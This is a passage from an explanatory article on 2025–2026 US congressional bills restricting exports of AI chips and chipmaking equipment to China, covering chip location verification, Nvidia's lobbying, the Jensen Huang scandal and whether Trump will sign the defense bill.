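The courts would probably add little oversight, because the bill would become part of ECRA, which shields BIS from most lawsuits over its decisions. A judge might enforce the flat ban on restricted chips, but is much less likely to review whether BIS was right to certify a particular buyer.

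### Tracking chips and restricting the machines that make them

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Rocco describes it in an advocacy group's endorsement, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, as requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. By December, according to Faisal, the Commerce Department could require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". The second option could be much weaker if it only required owners to keep records of their chips.

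One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Johor, a center of Malaysia's data center industry. A round trip between them therefore takes at least 26 milliseconds. If a chip replies to a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometers of the server. A smuggler who delays replies can only make the chip seem farther away, provided the chip protects the key it uses to identify itself. This would help find an H200 that had been moved from Malaysia to China, but not a military user who accessed one remotely.

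The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Faisal reports that during negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

This bill would not change H200 licensing, but it could make each imported H200 worth more to its buyer. Chinese chipmakers already can't meet domestic demand, and the bill could make it harder for them to maintain their equipment.

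### From the GAIN AI Act to the 2027 defense bill

Banks's GAIN AI Act, a narrower measure that Congress considered in 2025, would have made chipmakers fill outstanding American orders before selling to China and barred them from offering better prices abroad. The Senate passed it in October as part of its defense bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* lists Microsoft among the supporters, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the opponents.

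The House bill had no such provision, and Nvidia lobbied against the provision with the White House's backing. Negotiators left it out of the final text, which the House Armed Services Committee released on December 7, 2025, according to MeriTalk. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day. Banks got part of what he wanted in January 2026, when BIS included conditions on American supply in its rule.

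Khawam (2026) writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the administration upended a bipartisan consensus on restricting China's access to the best chips. Most of that consensus survived in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three bills with support from both parties, and in July senators put them in the manager's amendment to their defense bill, a package of changes that the bill's managers support.

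The larger bill then stalled for unrelated reasons. On July 14, Democrats voted against starting debate on it because of its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a version that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed.

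### The objections

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Much of the tech industry also opposed the three bills, though companies differed on which one worried them most.

*Say no to veto*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the AI OVERWATCH Act, argues that American chipmakers need revenue from China to pay for research. This is a serious argument about future sales of Blackwell chips, but Nvidia is not selling those chips in China now. Losing H200 sales would reduce revenue only slightly in the short run, since Nvidia earned little from the chip in China even before it stopped shipping it there.

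The piece also argues that a congressional veto would send a bad signal to allies. That objection is weaker because the bill puts the new restrictions only on China and other "countries of concern". In April, the senators also proposed exempting trusted American companies from some existing license requirements when they keep control of their chips abroad. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, among other conditions.

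A better objection is that the bill would fix today's judgment in law. The H200 will be far behind the best American chips by 2028, and the case for selling China something slightly better may be stronger then. But BIS could not license a newer chip that exceeded the 2023 thresholds, even one slower than the H200. The bill's supporters presumably see this as an advantage, since a fixed ban would also stop a president from offering Beijing Blackwell chips in a trade negotiation.

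China's embassy in Washington objected to all three bills. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, said in July that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The MATCH Act probably worries Beijing most, because China has itself kept most approved H200s out of the mainland.

### How the Huang affair moved the bills

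In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made legislation more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that there was "a developing consensus" in Congress on limiting chip exports. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) also reported that members were pushing a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. Faisal reports that leaders have since included remote-access language in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

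After Nvidia reinstated Huang, House investigators questioned him for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, where Warren said the main questions were how he had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

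Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, which helps the case for the Chip Security Act. Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Nvidia has softened its position at least on remote access, announcing in November that it would support legislation on the subject. Its view of chip sales has changed less, and Huang still warned in his remarks for the House investigators that restrictions would protect Huawei.

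The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mattered more to the bills than Huang did. Scott first backed them on the morning of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed.

His committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lawmakers have criticized Lutnick over Nvidia's exports and the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List. If Congress votes on the defense bill before December 17, his testimony will come too late to change it.

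### Will Trump sign it?

In July the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills. Its record suggests reluctance, since it helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, and Trump called Huang twice while he was out of his job. But ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in October 2025 that they had discussed chip purchases but not Blackwell. Trump would give up little by accepting an 18-month ban on chips he has not offered to China, whereas terminating the H200 licenses would directly reject his policy.

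Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have no choice but to bargain. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and when Trump vetoed one in December 2020, it overrode the veto.

On December 4, Faisal cited a Bloomberg report that leaders expected to release the package as soon as that week. Both chambers would then have to pass the same text. If they don't finish before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bills expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
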